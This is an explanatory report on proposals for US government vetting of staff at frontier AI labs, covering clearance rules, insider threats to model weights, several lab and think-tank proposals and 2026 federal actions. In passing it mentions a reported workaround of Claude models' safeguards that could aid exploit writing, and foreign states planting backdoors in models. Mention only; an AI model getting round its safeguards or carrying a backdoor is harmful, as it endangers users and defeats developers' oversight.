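# Government vetting of AI lab staff who hold no classified contract

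## What is government vetting, and why can most AI lab staff not get it?

Government vetting is any check of a person's trustworthiness that a government body carries out or decides. Its best-known form in the United States is the security clearance, a federal agency's finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a stated level. Agencies mostly clear their own employees, members of the armed forces, and employees of private companies that do classified work for them. Most staff at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, belong to none of these groups, because their employers mainly build commercial products from research that the government has never classified. Some people now propose that the government vet them anyway, arguing that they have access to things foreign intelligence services want.

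### What lab staff can reach

A trained AI model consists of weights, billions or trillions of numbers that a computing cluster has gradually adjusted until the model does its tasks well. Training can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the resulting files fit on a few storage drives. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines and retrain it to drop the refusals its developer built in, and the developer has no way to recall the copy.

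Training code and research notes are also worth stealing because they record how to make the next model, including which experiments failed. Much of this knowledge is also in employees' heads, where file permissions can't protect it. Unreleased models are another target. A lab usually works with a new model internally for some time before releasing it to customers, sometimes in versions without the public product's safeguards, so a thief may get a capability that nobody outside the lab has yet prepared for.

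Lab employees have different levels of access. Researchers who train and test models, engineers who run the computing clusters, and administrators who control other people's accounts may be able to access the model weights. A larger group can use an unreleased model through an internal interface but can't copy it. Security specialists use the term "insider threat" for the risk that someone with authorised access will steal or leak information or sabotage systems. Defences against outside hackers do little to prevent this. In 2024, for example, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding with taking AI trade secrets from Google while he worked there as an engineer.

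In law, all of this is ordinary company property. Under eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the federal rule on how companies must handle government secrets, information is classified only if the government has determined, under an executive order or the Atomic Energy Act, that it must be protected for national security, and has designated it as such. A less strict federal label, "controlled unclassified information", does not cover a lab's own weights either, because it excludes information that a private organization keeps in its own systems, unless the information came from an agency or the organization created or holds it for one.

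### The ordinary route to a clearance

Companies handle government secrets under the National Industrial Security Program, which President George H. W. Bush created by executive order in January 1993. The Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence each oversee the program for the companies under their charge. Most contractors deal with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department. In July 2024, its director at the time told senators that it provided vetting for 95 percent of the federal government and had conducted 2.7 million investigations in the previous year, according to the hearing record in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Personnel Vetting, Security Clearance Reform, and Trusted Workforce 2.0* (2026).

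The route to vetting begins with a classified contract, which is any contract, licence, agreement or grant that a company cannot perform without access to classified information. The contract document itself may be unclassified. The term also covers bidding if bidders need access to classified information.

Next, the company needs a sponsor, because it "cannot apply for its own" clearance, according to the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. The sponsor must be the government office that places the contract or a contractor that already holds a clearance. DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request* explains that the agency then checks whether the company has a legitimate need to see classified information for work on a classified contract.

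If the need is real, the agency examines the company before clearing any of its staff. A company that passes receives a facility clearance, which concerns the business more than the building. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of its insider threat programme must all hold clearances. The company must also not be under foreign ownership, control or influence to a degree that the agency judges inconsistent with the national interest, and this question arises for any lab that has raised money abroad. The Defense Security Service's *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2018), issued by DCSA's predecessor, gave a newly sponsored company 20 days to file its legal documents and 45 days to submit its managers' questionnaires.

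To seek a clearance for an employee, the employer has to determine that the employee cannot do the contract work without classified access. According to DCSA's *FAQs*, individuals cannot apply on their own. An employer may start the process for a recruit only after it has made a written offer and the recruit has accepted in writing, and the job must begin within 45 days of the clearance. So even a company with plenty of classified work cannot have the government screen its applicants before it makes offers.

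The employee gives fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86 (SF-86), about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, money, drugs and police record. The company's security officer checks that the answers are complete. The company may not use them for anything else, and the officer may not share them within the company. A new questionnaire is being introduced to replace the SF-86. According to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform, agencies collected just over 300 of the new questionnaires in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 and plan to use the new form for all vetting by September 2027.

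A background investigation follows, in which investigators run automated record checks and, where the case calls for it, interview people. *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, a Homeland Security News Wire article by someone who held executive posts at the CIA and the National Security Agency, lists employment, finances, foreign contacts, travel, crime and drug use among the subjects, and employers, neighbours, friends and family among the people investigators may question. Secret and Confidential clearances need the same tier of investigation, and Top Secret needs a deeper one. Some agencies add a polygraph.

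Investigators collect facts about a person, and an adjudicator decides whether that person is an acceptable security risk. The adjudicator applies 13 published guidelines and what officials call the whole-person concept, which means weighing everything reliable that the government knows about the person, good and bad. If the case is decided against a contractor's employee, the employee can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, cross-examine witnesses there, and take the result to an appeal board.

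After a favourable decision, the employee must still sign a nondisclosure agreement with the government and have a need to know the particular information before the employer may give access to it.

The checks continue after that. Until recently the government reinvestigated people every few years. DCSA ended those reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026 and now relies on continuous vetting: repeated automated searches of criminal, financial and other records, with a new questionnaire every five years. The trade outlet ClearanceJobs reports about 984,000 enrolments from industry, roughly a quarter of all enrolments in the current version of the programme. Someone has to look into every alert the searches produce. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that pending alerts requiring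 further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter.

All this takes a while. DCSA's 2026 averages for contractor staff, as ClearanceJobs reports them, are:

| Clearance | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |

The government aims to complete the whole process in 75 days for the deeper tier and 40 for the lighter one. Older figures look better partly because agencies used to leave out the slowest tenth of cases, and Congress's audit office, GAO, found that much of the data from 2020 to 2024 understated the time. An agency can shorten the wait by granting temporary eligibility, normally for up to a year, if nothing adverse has turned up. Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* reports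 that a DCSA official told a conference in June 2026 that AI tools could cut some parts of the process "from months to hours".

### Where a lab without a classified contract drops out

A lab that neither holds nor is bidding for a classified contract fails at the first step, because it has no need for access that a sponsor could certify. Without a sponsor it cannot get a facility clearance, and without that clearance its employees cannot enter the vetting process through their employer. This is true however dangerous an employee could be to the company or the country. The programme protects secrets that the government gives to companies or that companies produce for it, and it examines people only to the extent that they will handle those secrets.

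The agencies have refused roughly similar requests before. The Defense Security Service warned newly sponsored firms in its handbook that requiring background investigations to fill certain positions, or to let people into certain spaces, does not qualify a company for a facility clearance. Briefing slides from DCSA (2019) repeat this and add that even requiring a person to hold a clearance is not the same as requiring access to classified information. A lab that wanted the government to vet everyone who can copy its weights would be asking for what these two documents rule out.

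An agency could clear some lab employees without a contract. The rule's text on eCFR leaves agencies free to grant access to any individual they designate, under other executive orders and outside the industrial programme. The Department of Homeland Security can also share classified information with chosen people and organisations under a programme for critical infrastructure. But these arrangements also exist to let people see classified information, so they suit a security chief who needs a threat briefing much better than a few hundred engineers who don't need one.

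Some labs hold defence contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But a defence contract is classified only if the work requires access to secrets, and even then it covers only the people who do that work and the few managers who must hold clearances on the company's behalf. The employer must limit its requests to the minimum number of staff the contract needs, and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees". An engineer who maintains the cluster used to train the next commercial model does not become eligible through a colleague's work on a Secret project. A lab also cannot put forward its subcontractors' employees. Non-citizens can receive only a limited authorisation, which is rarely granted.

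### Four things that people call a clearance

In conversation, and in some proposals, "clearance" can mean any of four things, ranging from a call to a former employer to permission to read intelligence reports.

| | Who decides | What the decision rests on | Can a lab without a classified contract get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private background check | The employer | Court records, references, proof of degrees, sometimes credit history | Yes, within employment and privacy law |
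| Government record check | A government agency | A search of government files by name or fingerprint | Only where a law or programme provides for it |
| Full government adjudication | A government agency | Questionnaire, background investigation, published guidelines | Not through the industrial programme |
| Access to secrets | The agency or cleared company that holds them | Eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement, need to know | No, unless an agency chooses to share |

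An adjudication goes deeper than a record check. A record check shows whether a person already appears in a file, such as an arrest record or a watch list. It will not show that someone with a clean record has large debts and a brother in a foreign ministry. An adjudicator may learn both from the questionnaire and the interviews, and then has to judge how much they matter.

A person can be eligible for access to classified information without having it, in practice as well as under the rules. The Performance Accountability Council publishes separate counts of Defense Department personnel, including contractors, who are eligible and have access and those who are eligible but have none. An employee whose project ends can lose access but keep eligibility, and the employer must continue to report adverse information about that person. The government also vets people for nonsensitive public trust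 positions, in which a worker who abused the job could damage public trust but not national security. The government can therefore vet someone who will never see classified information. But these people work for the government, directly or as contractors, and an agency has a reason to vet them. Staff at a lab with no such tie lack a sponsor with the authority to request vetting.

### What a lab can do by itself

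Such a lab can still run private background checks and control its own systems, and the system controls may matter more. It can reduce the number of people who can copy weights, require two of them to approve sensitive actions, log what they do, and watch for unusual patterns. It can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights, so that copying a large model would take long enough for someone to notice. Anthropic announced a control of this sort in May 2025. A lab can apply these controls without anyone's permission, but it has no general right to search FBI or intelligence files for a candidate's name, and a foreign intelligence service that places a recruit will pick one whose references and court records come back clean.

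## Who has proposed government vetting of lab staff, and what would each proposal do?

People who want the government to vet lab staff disagree about what the vetting is for. AI companies have asked for clearances mainly so that the government can share secrets with them. Security researchers want a better way to decide whom a lab can trust with model weights. Some writers on export control want checks that would let foreign researchers keep their jobs. The number of people who would need vetting depends on the purpose, because a few security staff can receive a warning for a whole company, but a check meant to stop theft has to cover everyone who could commit it.

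### Clearances for receiving warnings

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what to put in a national plan for AI. Anthropic (2025) answered in March with a list of ways to make frontier labs more secure, one of which was to "expedite security clearances for industry professionals to aid collaboration". Under the other proposals on the list, labs and intelligence agencies would warn each other about attacks through classified and unclassified channels, like the information-sharing centres that critical infrastructure industries use. Companies and agencies would also monitor adversaries' AI capabilities together, with help from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

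The argument starts from US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Whoever steals a trained model gets the product of those chips' computing power without needing the chips, so Anthropic warned that the theft of a single frontier model could damage the whole system of controls. If an intelligence agency learns that a foreign service is preparing such a theft, the lab needs to hear about it in time to act. The most useful part of the warning, such as which employee or supplier the service is targeting, may well be classified.

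Anthropic's request for clearances is one line long, and the company did not say which employees should get them, which agency would sponsor them, or what legal authority it would use. Faster processing would not help the many lab staff who have no sponsor. It also would not do much to protect the weights from a dishonest engineer, because the clearances would go to people who need to read the warnings.

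OpenAI (2025) replied a week later and proposed a voluntary partnership, with the Commerce Department as the single point of contact between AI companies and the government. Companies that joined would receive classified intelligence on threats such as Chinese economic espionage. They would also get protection from state laws on frontier model security, though Congress would have to pass a law to provide it. OpenAI did not ask for individual clearances or explain who inside a company could read the intelligence.

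OpenAI did ask the government to speed up facility clearances, which it said can take a year or longer, for labs "committed to supporting national security". It wanted agencies to commission custom models trained on classified data, for example for geospatial intelligence, and labs need a facility clearance to do that work. This is ordinary classified contracting, and only the people who work on those models would get clearances as a result. The submission's only other mention of staff checks is in its advice on exports, where they are one of the conditions that data centres in allied countries might have to meet.

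An earlier policy paper, OpenAI's *AI in America*, suggests a way to use secret intelligence without clearing many lab employees. It proposes that government experts "with access to classified threat intelligence" work directly with labs on national security testing and protective measures. These experts could tell a lab what to fix without telling it how they know. But the lab would be spending money on advice it can't check, and its security chief might reasonably want to see the evidence.

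Either way, the necessary channels would have to be built first. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) found that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use classified intelligence in government tests of AI models "do not currently exist in usable form". Khan also thought that passing intelligence on might be much harder than gathering it.

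### Screening people who can reach the weights

A lab could receive every warning the government has and still not know whether one of its engineers works for a foreign intelligence service. Sella Nevo treats this as a separate problem in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Nevo was the first author of the RAND Corporation's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined security levels for AI systems. A system at the highest level, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The attacks the report lists include bribing employees, extorting them and getting an agent hired.

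Nevo asks the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies defend their networks, to work with DCSA on a screening process for AI staff who have access to sensitive systems. The process should balance security against the speed of hiring. It may need changes to the law, including exceptions to employment law, and Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. Nevo separately asks for faster clearances for key industry staff so that agencies can share classified information with them, a request much like Anthropic's.

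Nevo argues for government involvement because labs bear only part of the harm when their security fails. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model and saves it for wartime, the company loses no profit in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind rivals that don't. Similarly, a lab that spends months investigating a candidate may lose that person to a competitor that makes an offer within a week. A federal process could impose the same delay on every lab, but only if every lab had to use it. Nevo leaves open whether they would. Nevo wants the tools to be ready so that the government could later require labs to use them, reward labs that do, or let each lab choose. Nevo also doesn't settle whether an agency or the lab would decide each person's case.

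Nevo also proposes that the government pay tens of billions of dollars for data centres secure enough for SL5 and own them, while private partners help run them. Only vetted people needed at the site could enter. The legal question is easier here because the government can decide who enters its own buildings. Nevo also wants the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter as an exercise, sometimes using an insider's credentials. These exercises would show how much a single bad hire could steal, which would be useful to know before deciding how many employees need deep vetting.

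The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with labs' security staff to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, has proposed the most detailed personnel scheme. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is designed to counter an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and a budget of up to $1 billion. A lab that followed the draft would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on the access it gives to protected models and critical infrastructure, and review the levels every year.

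| Sensitivity level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure questionnaire, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Standard nondisclosure agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| 3 | The same questionnaire, closer monitoring | Also reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also verified interviews with the employee and references | Also giving notice of travel, acknowledging two-person approval |
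| 5 | The same, with intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Also special rules for custodians of weights, restrictions after leaving |

Thiergart and colleagues propose that every employee, even at level 1, complete a "Private SF-86" modelled on the government's questionnaire. The lab could check the answers only against sources that a private company may lawfully use. It would screen people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, compared with five years between federal questionnaires. The levels would also apply to outside developers of critical hardware.

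Thiergart and colleagues also plan for screening to fail sometimes. Two people, at least one of them at level 5, would have to approve any operation on the protected weights. The lab would physically limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

Level 5 is for custodians of the weights, which sounds like a small group, but the draft's escort rule could make it a large one. The draft puts every access point to the lab's protected internal network inside a guarded "Red Zone", which only level 5 staff may enter without an escort. A level 4 researcher would need a level 5 colleague alongside the whole time. Since researchers would develop and train models on this network, a lab would have to escort a great many of them or put them through its deepest vetting.

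The lab would make all these decisions itself. Thiergart and colleagues describe the scheme as the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearance programs", but the first open question in their draft is whether private vetting can be sufficient for SL5. If it can't, they name three ways to bring in the government, without choosing among them: classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, or a new law. They also haven't settled how to screen non-citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring is feasible under strict state privacy laws. Their doubts deserve some weight because the contributors include a former cybersecurity director of the NSA and senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, who would have to run such a scheme. The task force says contributors do not necessarily endorse the draft.

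Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, goes further in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) and would make vetting compulsory for some staff. The rules would get stricter as models become more dangerous. A task force of lab executives, independent computer scientists and security officials would set the thresholds. They would consider whether a model has military as well as civilian uses, and whether it can make decisions on its own, plan strategically and hold on to its goals when someone tries to interfere. Staff working on high-risk models would need "federal vetting and clearance" and continuous security training.

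Arnold would pair this with a new classification system that makes high-risk models, and the methods for building them, state secrets. If the weights were classified, anyone who worked on them would need a clearance and could get a sponsor for it. An employee who refused vetting would have to work on something else. For models of intermediate risk, Arnold wants the state to enforce secrecy around weights and new algorithms but doesn't mention clearances. It is therefore unclear who would vet the people keeping those secrets.

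Arnold would go this far because the present approach catches spies after they have got in, and cites the indictment of a Google engineer over stolen AI technology as a success that came too late. Arnold sees labs trying to build human-level AI as more like private nuclear facilities than drug companies, and argues that no company can be expected to hold off a foreign intelligence service alone. Arnold has written at length about the harms of government secrecy but still thinks the danger justifies it here. The proposal does not extend to a Manhattan Project for AI, the kind of government-run effort that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024.

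Some of Arnold's evidence, from an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, concerns weaknesses that vetting lab staff would do little to fix. Most of the examples involve equipment: attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000, Chinese components that could contain back doors, and a way to work out a small model's design from its hardware's electricity use. The report is more relevant to vetting where it covers Chinese human intelligence, which Arnold thinks probably already provides access to critical intellectual property.

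ClearanceJobs also argues that secure AI development needs cleared staff. It runs a job board for cleared workers, so it has an interest in there being more of them. Its example is a hypothetical government programme in a highly secure facility. Agencies can already require clearances for such classified work, so the example doesn't show that a lab's commercial research needs cleared staff.

### Keeping foreign researchers in their jobs

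On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreign persons inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and stopped its foreign staff from using them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June but could impose similar ones on another model or lab. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 Just Security article, cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees from frontier models, until the industry objected.

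The order rested on the "deemed export" rule in US export law. If a company in the United States lets a foreign person see controlled technology, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. Defence contractors and chipmakers have complied for decades by writing technology control plans, which set out who may see what, and the Commerce Department expects these plans to include personnel screening. Other companies can log who opens a controlled file, but such logs are not enough at an AI lab, because a powerful model can generate controlled information on demand. A foreign employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help build a biological weapon might receive some without anyone planning it. Just Security therefore recommends that labs log prompts to internal models and the responses.

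It also wants labs to match the depth of vetting to the employee's access:

- Most foreign employees would need only a check of their status and a search of government lists.
- Those who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous cyber or weapons abilities, would go through a review of their "substantive contacts" with certain countries. This covers regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.
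- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and stay under continuous vetting. The lab would judge them by an adapted version of SEAD-4, the directive that contains the 13 guidelines for federal clearances.

The contacts review comes from an existing rule on arms exports, under which nationality alone does not bar an employee from defence information. Two researchers from the same country could therefore get different results. One who emigrated as a student and has no business ties there might pass easily, while one with a stake in a company there would be questioned more closely.

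Under one approach, the lab would run the checks with some government help. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, includes personnel vetting in the help that agencies may offer AI companies. Just Security suggests that agencies could withhold sensitive counterintelligence information and send the lab only a recommendation about access, which would also reduce conflict with a California law on background reports. The lab would benefit from intelligence agencies' knowledge, which a private investigator can't provide. But it would have to act without seeing all the reasons, and Just Security describes no way for the employee to contest the recommendation.

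The argument for taking this trouble is that American labs depend on foreign researchers. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites the research group MacroPolo's finding that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had a first degree from China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. China recruits from the same pool. If American labs stop hiring these people, or make them feel that their work will always be restricted, some will take their skills to China, which the controls are supposed to hold back.

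Graded vetting would not solve the problem for everyone. Export rules let companies share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no such exception covers Chinese nationals. A lab has to apply for a licence for each Chinese employee and keep that person away from the controlled work while it waits. The government's policy is to refuse licences for sharing technical data on weapons with Chinese nationals. Just Security accepts that labs may have to exclude some employees from tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model, which is a much narrower restriction than excluding them from the models altogether.

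### The Humans First campaign and company-run screening

Humans First, which campaigns for democratic oversight and local control of AI, sees foreign staff mainly as a danger. Its chair, Amy Kremer, told Fox News Digital that AI companies hold sensitive information and have fewer federal safeguards than other industries, the Indian newspaper Mint reported in autumn 2026. She argued that a spy doesn't need to steal a whole model, because just learning what a company is working on and who its partners are would be useful.

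A case from early October gives her point some support. According to Mint, prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI dismissed him after his arrest. If the allegation is true, grading staff by their access to weights might not have helped, because bugging a meeting room doesn't require that access. Alfozan is a Saudi citizen and a permanent resident of the United States, so export law does not count him as a foreign person. A scheme limited to foreign persons, like Just Security's, would not have covered him.

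In the remarks that Mint reports, Kremer names no procedure, agency or legal basis for screening anyone. Focusing on foreign nationals would also miss part of the threat, because citizens can be bribed or extorted too.

OpenAI would leave the screening to companies. Its June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation, which Khan reproduces with a commentary, would require them to secure unreleased weights with "cybersecurity and insider-threat protections", but it does not give any agency the job of vetting employees. Independent auditors would check each large developer's compliance every year. Separate assessors, certified by the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would periodically review the security of those developers' models.

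Screening by the lab itself has practical advantages, because a lab knows which of its jobs are sensitive and can restrict someone's access the same day without waiting for an adjudicator. But it is hard to tell whether a lab's screening is any good. Khan points out that the companies would hire and pay their own auditors, and that hardly anyone is qualified to do this work yet. Khan thinks the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier labs. Officials could then inspect a lab's screening process without investigating individual staff.

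Some opponents of regulation would object even to that. According to Arnold, who disagrees with them, they argue that companies already have strong reasons to behave responsibly because they want neither Chinese domination nor a technical catastrophe. In their view, the government should let companies innovate quickly and use export controls to slow China down. This argument is more convincing for secrets whose loss would hurt the company itself than for Nevo's example of a backdoor that a foreign state saves for a war, which would mostly harm other people.

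### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Purpose | People covered | Who decides | Legal basis claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Receive classified warnings | "Industry professionals", not specified further | Not stated | None |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Receive classified warnings and do classified work | Companies that volunteer; no vetting of individuals requested | Commerce Department would oversee the partnership | Existing facility clearances; an act of Congress to override state laws |
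| Nevo, 2025 | Protect weights; also receive warnings | Staff with access to sensitive systems | CISA and DCSA would design the process; who decides cases is open | Possible changes to employment law, with nuclear regulation as precedent |
| Thiergart and colleagues, 2026 | Protect weights | All staff, at five levels | The lab | Company policy and employee agreements; perhaps a new law for government help |
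| Arnold, 2025 | Protect weights and methods | Staff on high-risk models | Federal government | A new classification system |
| Just Security, 2026 | Keep foreign staff employable | Foreign persons, graded by access | The lab, on government recommendations | Export control rules; NSPM-11 for the assistance |
| Humans First, in Mint, 2026 | Reduce the risk from foreign staff | Foreign nationals at AI companies | Not stated | None |
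| OpenAI's blueprint, in Khan, 2026 | Protect unreleased weights | Left to each company | The lab, with outside audits | Proposed federal legislation |

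## What do federal policy and pending bills provide?

Just Security's plan for graded checks relies on a four-word offer of help that President Trump made on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on how military and intelligence agencies should buy, adapt and control AI. Other federal action on AI has affected lab staff mainly through export control. The bills in Congress that mention vetting would mostly require companies to report on it or agencies to write advice about it.

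### The offer in NSPM-11

Section 4(c) of the memorandum gave four officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The officials are the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) and the Director of the NSA, working through the NSA's AI Security Center. The partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, "assisting with personnel vetting", security research that companies cannot do alone, better protection of data centres, and the kind of technical support that defence suppliers already receive.

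Vetting is optional for both the officials and the labs. The officials could meet their deadline by sharing intelligence and running exercises, without vetting any employees. A lab can refuse, and section 4(c) contains no penalty for refusing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, also describe the partnerships as an offer to willing companies. If some labs accepted and others didn't, a foreign intelligence service could try to place its recruit at one that had declined.

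Trump did not specify the kind of check. The memorandum defines 11 terms, including "steerability" and "chain of command", but not vetting. An agency could be "assisting" if it suggested better questions for a lab's questionnaire, which would require no information about any individual. It could also search intelligence files for a candidate's name, or carry out a full background investigation, which would take months at DCSA's present speed. Trump also did not say whether the help is for applicants or existing staff, or extends to contractors. The only threat named in section 4(c) is "malicious distillation attacks", in which someone trains a copycat model on a better model's answers. An outsider can do that with a customer account, so vetting lab staff would not prevent it.

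The word "assisting" suggests that the lab would run the vetting and make the decision. Just Security reads it roughly this way, with agencies sending recommendations to the lab. But section 4(c) has no rule on who decides. Leaving the decision to the lab could also make little difference in practice, because few security chiefs would overrule an intelligence agency that advised against giving someone access to the weights.

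Trump's memorandum provides no money for vetting. He made all of it "subject to the availability of appropriations", so agencies have to pay for any vetting out of funds Congress has provided. He didn't mention charging the labs. An agency with a backlog would have to decide whether to vet a lab's engineers before or after its own cases.

The memorandum also creates no new legal power to vet anyone. Agencies must carry it out "consistent with applicable law", and it leaves their existing authority unchanged. An agency that wanted to investigate a lab engineer would therefore need some other authority, which the industrial security programme does not supply. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court, so a lab could not use it to demand help, and an employee who lost a job after a bad report could not use it to challenge the report, though other laws might apply.

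Some of the other help on the list could lead to clearances for a few people. An agency that wants to share classified threat intelligence with a lab could justify vetting a recipient there in the usual way, by pointing to the information it wants to share. This would meet the request Anthropic made in 2025.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report that any agency has helped a lab vet its staff under section 4(c). The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no agency has done so, because Trump did not ask the four officials to publish anything about the partnerships, and a classified annex to the memorandum, due in early September, could contain instructions that outsiders can't see. Agencies and labs also have reasons to keep quiet about how they look for spies.

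Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, and the White House budget director, Russell Vought, on 7 October, four days after the deadline. According to *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS, Banks wanted the Pentagon to find out what counterintelligence measures the labs already had, which assets they considered most sensitive, and how they controlled employees' access. He also asked which Pentagon offices were responsible for countering insider threats and what extra money or people they needed. Officials would have needed most of these answers before they could help a lab vet anyone, so the letter suggests that Banks, at least, knew of no programme for doing so.

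Some labs may also hesitate to accept help from these officials. In section 3(b) of the same memorandum, Trump told the Secretary of War, the DNI and other agency heads to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One policy is that no company should be able, without the government's approval, to disable or change an AI system the armed forces depend on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* links the contract rule to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic. The Vanguard USA (2026), a news site, reported in October that the dispute over limits on military use of Anthropic's models was continuing, and that the Pentagon had made agreements with eight other companies in May but left Anthropic out. Anthropic would have to think carefully before giving the Pentagon files on its employees.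 It could ask the Energy Department or the DNI instead, because section 4(c) does not require a company to hold a contract.

### The June letter to Anthropic

A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Commerce Department restricted some lab employees without vetting any of them. It did so in a 12 June letter to Anthropic about foreign persons' use of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to notify one company that it needs a licence for a particular product. Sending one is much quicker than writing a rule for a whole industry.

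The department was more worried about the models than about the staff. Mills (2026) writes in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that someone had reported a way around the models' safeguards that could let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. On 26 June the department exempted about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies from the controls on Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed restricted. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day. Mills's article appeared on a small news site, Auton AI News, but Just Security gives the same dates for the first letter and the withdrawal.

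For 18 days, an Anthropic researcher's citizenship could decide whether they could do their job. Under the letter, a foreign researcher with ten years of good conduct faced the same restrictions as one hired the week before, while an American in serious debt to a foreign lender could have kept working. The department could have considered individuals through licence applications, but applying takes time, and the controls ended in less than three weeks. Even the exemption of 26 June went to trusted organisations, with no reported process for judging their employees individually.

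The government has not imposed the broader ban on foreign employees that officials had reportedly floated. But the letter to Anthropic shows that the Commerce Department can get a similar result at one company by restricting a model, without a new law or any agency review of individual employees' records. A lab that expected another letter would have a practical reason to know its employees' immigration status and to be able to quickly cut off some employees' access to a model.

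### The executive order, the Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump's main order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, has no scheme for vetting lab staff. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* uses the term "insider-risk" once, in a provision that lets developers voluntarily allow the government to examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. That access is subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements. The insider-risk protections are probably meant to guard against officials who might misuse or leak a company's model, and they don't require the company to check its own engineers.

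The order also directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks, and to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". If agencies shared the classified versions, a few people at each lab would need clearances to read them, but agencies could give labs unclassified summaries instead. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing or releasing models. An agency therefore could not use this part to make government vetting of staff a condition of training a model, though Congress could still pass a law requiring it.

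The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, reached in September, is a voluntary agreement between Trump and six technology companies that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A company might include staff screening in its internal controls, and its auditor might then check whether the screening takes place. Public accounts of the Accord do not mention government vetting, and a company that ignored the agreement would face no legal penalty.

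In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (DNI), to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, as Gizmodo (2026) reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. The DNI is also one of the four officials whom Trump told to form partnerships under section 4(c). Clayton is therefore well placed to connect the Force with those partnerships, but no public plan appears to give the Force a role in vetting lab employees.

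### S. 5601 and the Pentagon's suppliers

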